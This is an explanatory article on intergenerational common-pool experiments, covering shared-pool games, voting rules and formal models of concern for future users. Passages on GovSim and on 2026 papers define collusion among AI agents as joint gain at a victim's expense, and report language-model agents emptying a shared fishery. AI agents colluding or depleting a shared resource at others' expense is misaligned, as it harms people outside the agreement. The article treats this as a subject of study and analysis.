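# Intergenerational common-pool games and concern for future users

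## Resource games played by successive groups

In an intergenerational common-pool game, groups of people take turns drawing on a shared resource, and what each group leaves determines how much the next can have. Researchers use these economic experiments, played for small sums of real money, to study choices like those about fisheries, forests and the climate, where the people who decide may be gone before the consequences arrive. The first such experiments appeared in the early 2000s.

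*Cooperating with the future* (2014), by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, introduced one of the simplest of these games. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each takes between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 and five new people face the same choice. If they take more, the pool stays empty and every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another follows. Players took part online for 50 cents plus a bonus of up to a dollar that depended on how the game went. Before deciding, they had to pass a quiz, and one question described five people who take 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17 units. These amounts add up to 56, so the group destroys the pool, even though three of the five took no more than an equal share of the 50.

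### The basic terms

The pool represents a common-pool resource, a stock that many people can draw on and that each unit taken reduces for the rest. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, give as examples an ocean fishery, a forest that people cut for timber, and the atmosphere as a place to put greenhouse gases. A generation is a group of players who decide once, or for a fixed period, and then pass the resource on. A player's contemporaries are the other members of the same generation, and later users are those who receive what is left. The limit of 50 units is the threshold, the largest total a generation can take if the resource is to renew. The 80% is the continuation probability, usually written δ.

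In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could earn more by changing only his or her own choice. A social optimum is the set of choices that gives everyone the highest combined earnings. *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment* (Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh, 2004) shows how far apart the two can be, even before later generations are considered. Three players each put between 0 and 8 units of effort into harvesting. If x is their total effort, the harvest is worth 0.6x up to a total of 9, and 8.1 − 0.3x beyond that. Each player receives a share in proportion to effort.

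The harvest peaks at a total effort of 9 units, so the social optimum is for each of the three players to put in 3 and earn 1.8. But a player who puts in 7 while the other two stay at 3 earns about 2.26 and reduces the others' earnings to about 0.97 each. Every player has this incentive, and it disappears only when all three put in 6 and nobody can gain by changing their effort alone. Each player then earns 0.9, half of what they would earn at the social optimum.

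The equilibrium is easier to find in the 2014 game. A player's earnings depend only on what he or she takes, so a selfish player takes 20 units whatever the others do, and a selfish generation empties the pool. The social optimum has to count every generation that might play. If each generation takes exactly 50 units, the expected total is 50 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.8² × 50 + … = 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250 units. If the first generation takes everything, the total is 100. With a threshold T and a continuation probability δ, preserving the pool gives a higher expected total as long as T/(1 − δ) is greater than 100. If the continuation probability had been 50%, preserving the pool and emptying it at once would have given the same expected total.

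Restraint means taking less than the amount that would maximise one's own payoff. A player who takes 10 units in the 2014 game shows restraint and earns half of what he or she could have.

### Why a later user is an outsider

Here, an outsider is anyone whose payoff depends on the players' choices but who cannot choose, bargain, repay or punish. Later users have no part in the decision that determines what they receive, though they make their own choice when their turn comes if any of the resource is left.

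Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how an intergenerational dilemma differs from an ordinary one. The first difference he gives is asymmetry. The earlier group has power over the later one, but not the reverse, and the people who decide give something up by holding back, while others benefit. In an ordinary public goods game, five people can pay into a pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who pays in 10 gets 4 back, whereas a player who leaves 10 units in the 2014 pool gets none of them back.

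It follows that reciprocity is impossible, which is Hauser's next feature. Those who made the sacrifice have left by the time later people could return the favour. Fischer and colleagues point out that two-way communication, collective action and indefinitely repeated play, which had reduced overuse in single-generation experiments, are not easily available between distant generations. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, similarly note that future people cannot bargain with, vote against or punish those who decide now.

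Hauser adds that these dilemmas are typically, though not always, global. Scale matters a great deal for climate policy but is not a factor in a five-person game, so we can't infer from such a game whether fifty countries could do what five players did.

*Why we need future generations* (Corvino, 2022) argues that future generations already affect the well-being of people now living, because the prospect of them allows the present economy to stay directed towards the future and preserve its capital. If this is right, people outside the laboratory do get something from their successors. The games exclude this benefit. In the 2014 game, a player earns the same whether or not a next generation follows, so later users are outsiders in a way that real future people may not fully be.

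### Four kinds of later user

The phrase "the next round" can hide very different situations, and whether the later user is an outsider depends on who plays it.

In some games the same players return each round, so they bear part of the harm from their own overuse, and restraint may just be sensible planning. Agents also return each round in GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*, measured how much difference it makes when the same players return. Players in groups of three each chose between 1 and 11 tokens, which represented emissions. Choosing 7 tokens maximized a player's earnings in the current round, whatever the other two chose, but the group's total reduced what anyone could earn in the next round. At the start, 7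 tokens earned 937 experimental dollars and 4 tokens earned 703. If all three players chose 7, the most anyone could earn in the following round was 453. The social optimum was 4 tokens each, and the chance of a further round was three in four.

When the same three people played every round, groups averaged 13.6 tokens, close to the optimum. When new people came in each round and earned money only from their own round, the average rose to 18. In another version with new people each round, players also received everything their successors earned, and groups averaged 15.3. This was not statistically significantly different from the returning players' average, but over time the returning players settled near 12 tokens, while the groups with a stake in their successors settled near 16. Sherstyuk and colleagues attributed part of this gap to uncertainty about what successors would do. Indifference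 to successors cannot explain why these players took more than the optimum, since they had every financial reason to protect the future.

Groups chose 18 tokens on average, while purely selfish groups would have chosen 21, so these players did hold back for people they would never meet. But a player who chose 6 tokens instead of 7 gave up only 26 experimental dollars, about 50 cents. The average also comes from just four chains of groups, one of which was far more restrained than the other three.

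In other games the generations overlap. Chermak and Krause (2002), in *Individual response, information, and intergenerational common pool problems*, had three players enter one period apart and stay for three periods each, so newcomers shared the resource with those already there. People whose time overlaps can reward and punish each other. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, worked out what such rewards and punishments could achieve among people who care only about themselves.

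In his model everyone lives through youth, middle age and old age, and the middle-aged decide how much to spend on a good that benefits only future people, such as the environment, and how much on support for the old. If the spending on the future is the only decision, selfish people spend nothing, since they gain from what earlier generations did and never from what they do themselves. The result changes once people tie the two decisions together, so that the next middle-aged generation supports the old only if the old paid their share of both when it was their turn. Write w for a person's lifetime wealth, b for what she spends on the old and f for what she spends on the future. Let V be the value she gets from the wealth she keeps, B the value of support in her own old age, and b′ the support she will receive if she has paid. Paying is worth her while when

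V(w − b − f) + B(b′) ≥ V(w) + B(0).

The left side is her payoff if she pays for both and her successors then look after her, and the right side is her payoff if she pays for neither and they abandon her. The condition does not include what future people gain from f, so, as Rangel notes, the return on the investment does not affect whether a selfish generation will finance it. Such a society could preserve a forest for centuries even if none of its members cared about the people who would later use it.

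That result shows what is possible in theory, but the arrangement is fragile. Rangel notes a proof by Bhaskar that in games of this type cooperation can collapse if each generation sees only the last few generations' actions. Hauser reports that Freitas-Groff and colleagues (2024) tested overlapping generations in an experiment and found only limited evidence that self-interest keeps cooperation going. Altruism, some expectation of repayment and other forms of regard for others all seemed to contribute. In an overlapping game, then, the young are outsiders only to players in their last period, who no longer need them and will be gone before they could return anything.

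A third possibility is that a player may be drawn again as a member of the next generation. Suppose an experimenter ran the 2014 game by picking five people at random each time from the same N volunteers, and suppose everyone else always takes 10. A selfish player who takes 20 gains 10 extra units and destroys the pool. If she takes 10, the pool survives, and she has a 5/N chance of being picked in each later generation. Over all the generations that might follow, she can expect (5/N) × 10 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 200/N units for herself. This is more than the 10 units she gives up if there are fewer than 20 volunteers. With ten volunteers she can expect 20 units, but with a thousand she can expect only a fifth of a unit. The later users are outsiders to her only to the extent that she is unlikely to be among them. If she holds back because she might play again, an observer who did not know how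 the experimenter recruited players could easily mistake her self-interest for generosity.

In the remaining case, each generation is a wholly different group, so the later users are complete outsiders, provided the experimenter keeps earlier players out. Hauser, Rand and colleagues took steps to screen out anyone who tried to take part twice. Bayle and colleagues had each participant choose an amount for the first generation, one for the middle generations and one for the last. A computer then assigned each participant a single position. Nobody could gain from their own restraint, so the later users were still outsiders. But every participant had considered what it would be like to come later, which people in the first generation of an ordinary game need not do.

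### From overlapping groups to a single threshold

Chermak and Krause mainly studied how traits such as gender, religion and politics relate to resource use. Their players entered at staggered times, so about half of the periods had only one active player. Sadrieh gave each generation a single player, so players had no contemporaries to consider. Fischer and colleagues then combined groups of three with complete separation between generations. Each group decided once, the remaining stock grew at a fixed rate, and three new people received the result. They compared slow growth, fast growth and a version in which nobody inherited anything, and found that players held back somewhat but not enough to reach the social optimum.

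The 2014 game left out growth rates and returns to effort. Each generation passes on either a full pool or nothing, a choice that a newcomer can understand in a few minutes. Players almost always destroyed the pool when each decided alone and kept it when they voted. In *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs*, Ghinna and Kotani (2025) reviewed 119 publications on these topics and found that the 2014 paper was the most cited. Bayle and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing rule, with 60 units, a threshold of 30 and five generations.

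Hauser, Rand and colleagues acknowledge that their simple game leaves out some features of real future generations, who include our relatives, will probably be richer than we are, and may have technology that repairs some of the damage. People might reasonably leave less to richer or better-equipped successors, or more to their own grandchildren.

### What the amount left can reveal

What can we infer about players' concern for later users from how much of the resource they leave? Concern here means that a player puts a positive weight, β, on later users' payoffs for those users' own sake. If β is 0.1, a unit that a later user receives matters to the player a tenth as much as a unit she receives herself.

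Suppose a player in the 2014 game expects her four contemporaries to take 10 each and later generations to do the same. If she takes 20 instead of 10, she gains 10 units and later users lose an expected 200, so she will hold back if her β is above one twentieth. If she instead expects two of the four to take 20, the others will take 60 without her and the pool is lost whatever she does. Even a β of 1 then gives her no reason to leave anything. The same player, with the same concern for later users, therefore takes 10 in one group and 20 in the other. Another player with a β of zero may also take 10, because he expects to be drawn again or because he read the instructions as a hint that 10 was the right answer.

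## Who gains when a player takes less

A player who takes less than she could may be helping later users, but she may also be helping the people who share the resource with her now, or herself in a later round. Her restraint is good evidence of concern for later users only if neither she nor her contemporaries stand to gain from it. To check this, write a player's utility, the total value she places on an outcome, as

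U = own payoff + α × (contemporaries' payoffs) + β × (later users' payoffs).

The weight β is her concern for later users, and α is her loyalty to contemporaries. Each bracket contains a sum, in which the payoffs of people who may never get to play count at their expected value. For a selfish player, both weights are zero. A player with an α of 1 values a unit received by a contemporary as much as one of her own.

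The formula leaves out guilt, fairness and the pleasure of giving. It also leaves out what contemporaries want, counting only what they earn. If they also care about later users, a player might please them by taking less even though nobody in the group earns more.

### A pool with enough for every contemporary

In the 2014 game of Hauser and colleagues, the pool always holds enough for all five players to take the maximum, so when one player takes less, the others in her generation gain nothing. The generation as a whole earns the most by emptying the pool, and it gives up 50 units if it stops at the threshold.

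Suppose the other four take 10 each and every later generation takes exactly 50. The fifth player is then pivotal, meaning her choice decides whether the pool survives. If she gives up 10 units to save it, later users gain an expected 200, so a β of 0.05 is enough to justify the sacrifice. Her α makes no difference, because her contemporaries keep their 10 units whatever she does. If the other four take 50 between them, she can save the pool only by taking nothing, and a β of only 0.1 would justify that.

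Median voting changes who pays. Each player proposes an amount and everyone receives the middle proposal. Suppose two players propose 10 and two propose 20, so that the fifth player decides the result. If she proposes 10 instead of 20, she loses 10 units and so does each of her four contemporaries. She votes to preserve the pool if

200β ≥ 10 + 40α, which is the same as β ≥ 0.05 + 0.2α.

A pivotal voter with an α of zero still needs a β of only 0.05 to propose 10 instead of 20, but one with an α of 1 needs 0.25. A player with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1 takes 10 if she decides for herself and is pivotal. If she is the pivotal voter, she proposes 20, because she would need a β of 0.15 to propose 10. She cares about later users as much in both cases, but her concern for the other four players makes her vote to empty the pool.

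*Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* (Inoue, Mifune and Saijo, 2022) reports that people who helped future generations had a good reputation regardless of the cost to others now living. So a voter may not need to worry that her contemporaries will think badly of her for costing them money.

In an ordinary public goods game, voting can get even selfish players to contribute. If the experimenter doubles the pot and the vote obliges everyone to pay in 10, each player gets 20 back, so a selfish player votes for the largest payment allowed. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) stress in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* that this does not hold in the intergenerational game, because taking less never benefits the players who do it. A selfish voter in that game proposes taking 20, and so does a voter who is loyal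 only to her contemporaries.

### How far ahead a player looks

The figure of 200 units assumes that the player counts every later generation and expects them all to hold back. She might count only the next five people, who can expect 0.8 × 50 = 40 units. Or she might expect the next generation to empty the pool. That generation would then get 100 units if it came into being, for an expected gain of 80.

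| What the player counts | Expected gain to later users | β needed by a pivotal individual | β needed by a pivotal voter with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later generations, each taking 50 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A next generation that empties the pool | 80 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Only the next generation, taking 50 | 40 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A β of 1.25 means caring more about a stranger in the next generation than about oneself. The result is similar for a voter who gives contemporaries and later users the same weight. If she counts all later generations, she votes to preserve the pool if that weight is at least 0.0625. If she counts only the next one, no weight is high enough, because her four contemporaries lose 40 units, as much as the next generation can expect to gain, and she loses 10 herself. Someone who votes to empty the pool may therefore care a good deal about other people but not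 look far ahead.

Concern may also be weaker for more distant generations. In the model that Bayle and colleagues use, each generation values the total utility of the next, including that generation's concern for its own successors, so the weights on successive generations are β, β², β³ and so on. With these weights, a pivotal individual in the 2014 game needs a β of about 0.21, and a pivotal voter with an α of 1 needs 0.625. For their own 60-unit game, Bayle and colleagues calculate that a one-person generation will preserve the resource if β is above 0.5. This doesn't mean that their game requires ten times as much concern as the 2014 game, because their β measures something different and they assume a single player who gives up 30 units.

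All these thresholds also assume that the player knows she is pivotal. When players decide individually, she gives up 10 units for certain, but later users gain from this only if she is pivotal. If the probability of that is q, she needs a β of 0.05/q. Suppose each of the other four players takes 10 units with probability 2/3, close to the share of players who held back in the experiment, and otherwise takes 20. Then q is (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2, and she needs a β of about 0.25.

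A voter does not risk a wasted sacrifice, because her vote changes nobody's payoff unless it is decisive. The probability q that it is decisive multiplies both the cost and the benefit and so cancels out, and the condition remains β ≥ 0.05 + 0.2α however small q is. But a decisive vote to preserve also reduces her contemporaries' payoffs. With these numbers, the two effects almost exactly offset each other for a player whose α is 1, and voting makes preservation easier for anyone with a lower α.

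### The same concern under different rules

The required β also depends on features of the game unrelated to the player's character. Balmford and colleagues set the threshold at 40 units and the continuation probability at 70%. Each player then has to take 8 units instead of 20, giving up 12, and later users can expect 40 × 0.7/0.3, or about 93 units. A pivotal individual needs a β of about 0.13, and a pivotal voter with an α of 1 needs about 0.64. Someone with a β of 0.1 could preserve the pool in the 2014 game but destroy it in this one.

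In a version with a fixed end, the player's position matters too. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) gave three people 10 euros each and asked how much they would put into a group account. If the account reached 15 euros, a new group of three received the same endowment and faced the same decision. Otherwise, the game ended and later groups got nothing. There were at most four groups, and the members of the fourth received 5 euros each if the third had reached the threshold. Selfish players would keep everything, and all 12 participants together would earn 30 euros. If each of the first three groups gave exactly 15 euros, the 12 participants would earn 60.

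A pivotal member of the first group gives up 5 euros so that later groups can receive 45, which requires a β of 0.11. In the second group, the later gain is 30 euros and the required β is 0.17. In the third, the later gain is 15 euros and the required β is 0.33. The third group as a whole gives up 15 euros so that its successors can receive 15, so there is no overall gain. A person with a β of 0.2 would therefore give in either of the first two groups and keep the money in the third.

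Lohse and Waichman's version also keeps contemporaries' earnings separate. Money paid into the group account earns nothing for the group that pays it, so a person who keeps all 10 euros takes nothing from the other two members. They infer that if people punished others mainly for lost earnings, someone who gave nothing would have no punishment to fear. Nor would a pure altruist punish that person, since the fine would reduce a contemporary's earnings without helping anyone who came later.

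Bayle and colleagues use the phrase "intragenerational conflict" for their three-player game, which is slightly misleading. Each player can take at most 20 units from a pool of 60, so the players do not compete for units, and their joint earnings are highest when all three take the maximum. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that one player's taking does not reduce another's return, which makes the conflict weaker than in a standard common-pool game. Players who want to save the pool face a coordination problem because they need to rely on one another, but this problem arises only for people with a β above zero.

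### A harvest that contemporaries compete for

The harvesting game of Fischer and colleagues has a conflict over money. The three players together earn the most at a total effort of 9 units, where the harvest is worth 5.4 times the stock their generation inherits. All returns in the game are multiples of that stock.

A short calculation shows why the equilibrium is at 6 units each. Let xᵢ be one player's effort and x the total. Above 9 units, her share of the harvest is worth

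rᵢ = 8.1 × xᵢ/x − 0.3xᵢ.

An extra unit of effort changes this by 8.1 × (x − xᵢ)/x² − 0.3. She stops adding effort when the change is zero. If all three players choose the same effort, x is 3xᵢ and the condition becomes 1.8/xᵢ = 0.3, so each puts in 6 units. The total is 18 and the harvest is worth 2.7.

If one player cuts her effort from 6 units to 5 while the other two stay at 6, her return falls from 0.9 to about 0.882. Each of the others' returns rises from 0.9 to about 1.059, so together they gain about 0.318, which is 18 times what she loses. A player with no concern for later users would make this cut if her α were above one eighteenth.

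Later users gain as well. In the slow-growth version, the next generation inherits the current stock multiplied by 1 − (x − 6)/24, so each unit of effort a player withholds leaves it an extra 1/24 of the current stock. If the next generation plays the equilibrium, this is worth 2.7/24, or about 0.113, to its three members. The stock halves with each generation that plays this way, so even infinitely many later generations would gain only about 0.225 in total, which is less than the player's two contemporaries gain from her restraint.

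A player with an α of 0.06 and a β of zero would thus reduce their take by the same amount as one with an α of zero and a β of 0.08. Nobody could use their choices in this version alone to tell them apart, and players did hold back even when nobody inherited the stock.

Once total effort is down to 9 units, a player who cuts back further no longer benefits her contemporaries. If each player puts in 3 units and one of them cuts back to 2, she loses 0.6 and the other two earn exactly what they earned before. Only later users benefit, as in the 2014 game. But keeping the slow-growing stock at its current size requires a total of 6 units, or 2 from each player. A next generation whose players put in 3 units each would gain only 0.225 from the 0.6 she gives up. To justify the cut, she would need a β of about 2.7 if she counted only that generation, or one third if she expected an endless line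 of such generations, with the stock shrinking by an eighth each time. A player who stops at 3 units may therefore care about later users, but not enough to accept the loss from cutting back to 2.

Expectations about other players also have different effects in the two games. If a selfish player in the harvesting game expects the other two to put in 12 units between them, her best reply is 6 units. If she expects them to put in only 6, her best reply is 7, since there is more left for her to gain. Expecting restraint from her contemporaries therefore gives her a reason to take more, whereas in the 2014 game it gives a player who cares about later users a reason to take less.

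### A lake whose users return

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for studying language-model agents. In its fishery, the same five agents share a lake for up to 12 months, and no later group inherits the fish. The lake holds up to 100 tons. Each month every agent chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If the agents ask for more than the lake contains, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

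If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month. After 12 months each agent has 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, as groups running on the weakest of the models tested did, they average 20 tons each in total. Restraint therefore gives each agent six times as much fish, and selfish agents who planned ahead and trusted one another would choose it.

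They would each get slightly more, 130 tons, if they held back for 11 months and emptied the lake in the twelfth. Piatti and colleagues measure efficiency against a total of 600 tons, or 120 per agent, and a group that emptied the lake in the last month would still get the maximum score. However, the agents' instructions did not mention a last month, and gave each agent the goal of optimising its income "in the long run over many months".

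A selfish agent can still have reason to overfish. If the other four catch 10 tons each, the fifth can take the remaining 60 tons at once, as much as it would catch in six months at 10 tons a month. If it expects the others to keep limiting their catch, it therefore does better to join them only if it expects the fishing to last longer than six months. If it expects them to empty the lake now, limiting its own catch only leaves more fish for them.

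Loyalty to its contemporaries could also lead an agent to hold back, since taking 60 tons would deprive the other four of all their future catches. But β cannot affect the choice, because no one fishes after the last month and the formula's bracket for later users is empty. An agent could therefore keep the lake full all year without showing how it would treat a group that came after it.

### When players agree at later users' expense

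Players can also empty a resource by agreement. Collusion against later users is an agreement among the players that raises their joint payoff and lowers later users' payoffs, compared with having no agreement.

Other definitions are stricter or looser than this one. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), a common definition of collusion among AI agents has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a joint benefit at a victim's expense. The paper drops secrecy and intention, on the grounds that the victim suffers the same harm without them. That makes sense for detecting harm, but it would arguably cover five strangers who each take 20 units from the 2014 pool without communicating, and who would do the same if they didn't know the others existed. Requiring an agreement, secret or open, distinguishes collusion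 from separate acts of selfishness.

Collusion also has to be distinct from a failure to coordinate. *Colosseum* (2026) describes collusion as arising from undesirable cooperation, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists it alongside miscoordination and conflict as a core way that multi-agent AI systems fail. In the 2014 game, miscoordination and collusion leave the same empty pool. Five players who all want to save the pool may each take too much because they expect the others to do so. Five others who would each have taken 10 units may talk it over and agree to take 20 each. Their joint payoff rises from 50 units to 100, and later users lose an expected 200. Only the second group has colluded. Purely selfish players gain nothing by colluding, since each would have taken 20 anyway. A majority vote for 20 has the same effect as an agreement, although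 the outvoted players did not agree to it.

In the harvesting game, an agreement to maximise joint earnings usually helps later users. If three selfish players agree to put in 3 units each instead of 6, their joint return doubles and the next generation inherits 87.5% of the slow-growing stock instead of 50%. The deal would be collusion only if the players would otherwise have put in less than 3 units each. In the GovSim fishery, an agreement to catch 10 tons each benefits everyone in the game. A real fleet that agreed to catch less might raise the price of fish at its customers' expense, but in GovSim the price is fixed at a thousand dollars a ton and there are no customers.

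The 2014 game is the only one of the three in which the players' joint interest conflicts with that of later users over the whole range from preserving the resource to emptying it. In that game, a generation that agrees to serve its own interest empties the pool, because preserving it would mean giving up half of what the generation could earn. The table compares the three games.

| | Hauser and colleagues: shared pool | Fischer and colleagues: slow-growing stock | Piatti and colleagues: fishery |
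|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five people, once | Three people, once | The same five agents, for up to 12 months |
| Highest joint payoff | 100 units, by emptying the pool | 5.4 times the stock, at a total effort of 9 | 650 tons, by emptying the lake only in month 12 |
| Who gains if one player takes less | Later users, if she is pivotal | Contemporaries and later users above a total effort of 9; only later users below it | Contemporaries, and the agent itself if the others also hold back and the fishing lasts long enough |
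| Effect of loyalty to contemporaries | None under individual choice; favours emptying the pool under median voting | Favours restraint down to a total effort of 9 | Favours restraint |
| Effect on later users if players agree to maximise their joint payoff | They lose an expected 200 units if the pool would otherwise have survived | They inherit 87.5% of the stock instead of the 50% left at equilibrium | There are no later users |

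## Individual choice and majority voting in the Intergenerational Goods Game

Hauser and colleagues called their 2014 game the Intergenerational Goods Game. They started 20 pools under each of seven sets of rules, randomly assigned players to a set, and recruited the generations one after another. Later players learned whether the previous generation had preserved the pool, but not how many generations had come before. Here, a player "holds back" by taking or proposing no more than an equal share of the threshold (10 units in the basic game).

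### When each player decides alone

Under individual choice, 68% of players limited how much they took from the pool. Eighteen of the 20 games went on to a second generation, and only four of those 18 generations found a full pool. Two pools lasted until the third generation and none until the fourth.

People who arrived at an empty pool had nothing to decide, so the 68% describes far fewer people than the 480 recruited. Only 26 groups, or 130 people, faced a full pool, and six of those groups left it full for the next group. The average player took 11.5 units, or about 57 for a group of five, not far above the limit of 50. In most groups, only a minority of players took more than 10 units.

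The result doesn't seem to depend on the details of the online game. Lohse and Waichman ran their three-person version, in which players give money instead of taking units, with students at two German universities and for higher stakes. Again, 68% gave at least their equal share of 5 euros. Of 17 sequences of groups, five reached the second generation, two reached the third and none reached the fourth. They also report that a direct replication of the 2014 experiment produced nearly the same result.

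### The same choices under two rules

A short calculation shows how a group in which most people hold back can still destroy the pool. Suppose each player holds back with probability 0.68, independently of the others. Those who hold back take exactly 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Under individual choice, the pool survives only if all five hold back, and the chance of that is

0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15.

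Under median voting, everyone receives the middle proposal, which is 10 as long as at least three of the five hold back. Adding the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five do so gives

10 × 0.68³ × 0.32² + 5 × 0.68⁴ × 0.32 + 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.32 + 0.34 + 0.15 = 0.81.

The same people, with the same concern for later users, save the pool 15% of the time under individual choice and 81% under majority voting. The relative difference grows over successive generations. Three groups in a row would all save the pool about 0.3% of the time under individual choice and 53% under voting.

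The real groups did slightly better than 15%, at six of 26 (23%). Some players may have taken less than 10 and made up for a group member who took a little more, though with only 26 groups the difference could easily be chance.

When groups actually voted, a higher share of players held back (88%). All 74 generations that played under this rule preserved the pool, including 12 in a row in the longest game. Luck probably helped too. If 88% of voters hold back, a group fails about 1.4% of the time, and 74 groups would all succeed only about one time in three. Hauser and colleagues also simulated 10,000 pools, using new groups formed at random from their players' recorded choices. After 15 generations, 84% of these pools were still full, close to what a 1.4% failure rate would produce.

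The table gives the chance that a group saves the pool, on the same simple assumptions as before.

| Share of players who hold back | Individual choice | Median voting |
|---|---|---|
| 68%, as when players decided alone | 15% | 81% |
| 88%, as when players voted | 53% | 99% |

Changing only the rule adds 66 percentage points, and the change in choices then adds another 18. If the choices change first, they add 38 points and the rule then adds 46. Each change reduces the effect of the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between them, but the rule accounts for more than half of it in either order.

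Putterman (2014), in *A caring majority secures the future*, a commentary on the experiment, concluded that people's sacrifices benefit future generations only when majority rule curbs free-riders, the players who leave the sacrifice to others. As the title implies, the rule works only if a majority care about the future. If only 40% of players held back, a vote would save the pool about a third of the time. In the groups that failed, players who had proposed 10 units would still receive 20 each.

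### When restraint costs more or achieves less

Hauser and colleagues then tested voting under harder conditions. In two versions they lowered the continuation probability, so fewer later users could be expected to benefit. In two others they lowered the threshold, so each player had to give up more. The last column below shows the success rate among all generations that took part, including those that inherited an empty pool. For individual choice in the basic game, this rate was 6%.

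| Threshold | Continuation probability | Units each player gives up | Units later users can expect | Generations with the pool preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 | 200 | 100% |
| 50 | 70% | 10 | 117 | 94% |
| 50 | 60% | 10 | 75 | 89% |
| 40 | 80% | 12 | 160 | 81% |
| 30 | 80% | 14 | 120 | 71% |

Groups did much better in the 60% version, even though each unit that a player gives up there is worth 7.5 units to later users, compared with about 8.6 in the version with a threshold of 30. Voters who weighed their own sacrifice against the gain to later users should have found the 60% version the hardest. The groups seem to have responded more to how much they had to give up than to how much later users stood to gain.

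A simpler explanation for some of these failures may be that players aimed for 10 units because it is a round number and half the maximum. That is an equal share when the threshold is 50, but when the threshold is 30, an equal share is 6, and a group that settles on 10 destroys the pool.

The percentages also overstate the number of bad decisions, because a pool that fails early counts as a failure in every later generation. In each of the five voting conditions, at least 19 of the 20 first-generation groups preserved their pool. In simulations that accounted for differences in game length, a lower threshold still did more damage than a lower continuation probability.

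### When the vote binds only some players

In another version, which Hauser and colleagues call partial voting, three of the five players voted among themselves and each received the median of their three proposals. The other two each chose how much to take, without learning the result of the vote.

If 68% of players hold back, the three voters settle on 10 units about 76% of the time, and both free players hold back about 46% of the time. The pool therefore has a 35% chance of being preserved, which is higher than under individual choice and much lower than under a full vote. Among the first groups, 14 of 20 preserved their pool, twice the predicted rate. Either more than 68% of the players held back, or some took less than 10 units, which allowed others to take more.

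In simulations, however, only 1.5% of pools under partial voting were still full after 15 generations, compared with 84% under full voting. Each group had a 74% chance of saving the pool for the next generation, but the chance that 14 groups in a row would all do so was only about 1.5%.

The instructions for partial voting were harder, and Hauser and colleagues worried that only the sharper players would pass the quiz. They therefore required people in every condition to pass both the quiz for partial voting and one for a simpler version. About half of the recruits failed at least one quiz, so all of these results come from people who understood the rules fairly well.

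Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries to cut their emissions. The comparison is arithmetically reasonable, because a large emitter outside a treaty can undo what its members achieve. But the two cases differ in more than scale. As Balmford and colleagues point out, a climate negotiator may speak for a whole democracy. They also cite work by Milinski and colleagues (2016) in which cooperation fell when people elected representatives. The success of median voting among five strangers therefore can't be credited to democracy in general.

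### How much of the effect comes from changed choices

More players held back when they voted, so voting may change what people choose as well as how their choices count. Balmford and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two effects. It had 415 active players, a threshold of 40 units and ten pools in each of four conditions. Half the pools used individual choice and half used median voting. Within each half, players either knew the threshold or knew only that it lay between 30 and 50.

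The table shows how many of the groups that faced a full pool left it full. The counts are calculated from the percentages and sample sizes that Balmford and colleagues give.

| | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Median voting | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |

Voting made a very large difference. Uncertainty about the threshold had no statistically significant effect with or without voting, but the 25 groups without voting were too few to rule out an effect, and they nearly always failed, so they had little room to do worse. But *Climate policy commitment devices*, by Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues, reports an effect in a different game about using up fossil fuels over many generations. Players extracted less when they were less uncertain about where the climate threshold lay.

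Balmford and colleagues ran simulations to separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of changes in people's choices. For each condition, they simulated 1,000 pools over 20 generations, drawing groups of five at random from the recorded choices. With a known threshold and individual choice, 19.1% of the simulated groups preserved the pool. Counting those same choices as votes raised the figure to 32.8%. With the choices of people who had actually voted, it was 90.3%. On these numbers, the voting rule accounts for about 14 points of the 71-point difference between individual choice and voting, and changed choices account for the other 57.

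That is almost the opposite of the split in the 2014 data, probably because the middle figure is based on so few people. The simulation drew the first of the 20 generations from people who had played in a first generation, and the other 19 from people who had played later. But under individual choice with a known threshold, only two groups inherited a full pool. So 19 of every 20 simulated groups came from the same ten people, four of whom had limited what they took.

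The binomial calculation from the previous pages reproduces the result. If 40% of players hold back, at least three in a group of five do so about 32% of the time. In the first generation, 27 of the 50 players held back, which raises the chance to 57%. Averaging one generation at 57% and 19 at 32% gives 33%, almost exactly the figure that Balmford and colleagues report. If one more of the ten later players had held back, the average would have been about 50%, and with two more it would have been about 68%.

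For the uncertain threshold, the three simulated figures are 8.1%, 55.8% and 78.3%, so the counting rule appears to account for most of the increase. Balmford and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that players unsure of the threshold made more varied choices, so a few very large takes did more harm when the amounts were added up. That may be right, but this condition had only 15 later players, eight of whom held back. Balmford and colleagues found no significant difference between first and later generations' choices, which is a good reason to pool them. With all players pooled, the middle figures become about 53% for the known threshold and 46% for the uncertain one, and most of the contrast disappears.

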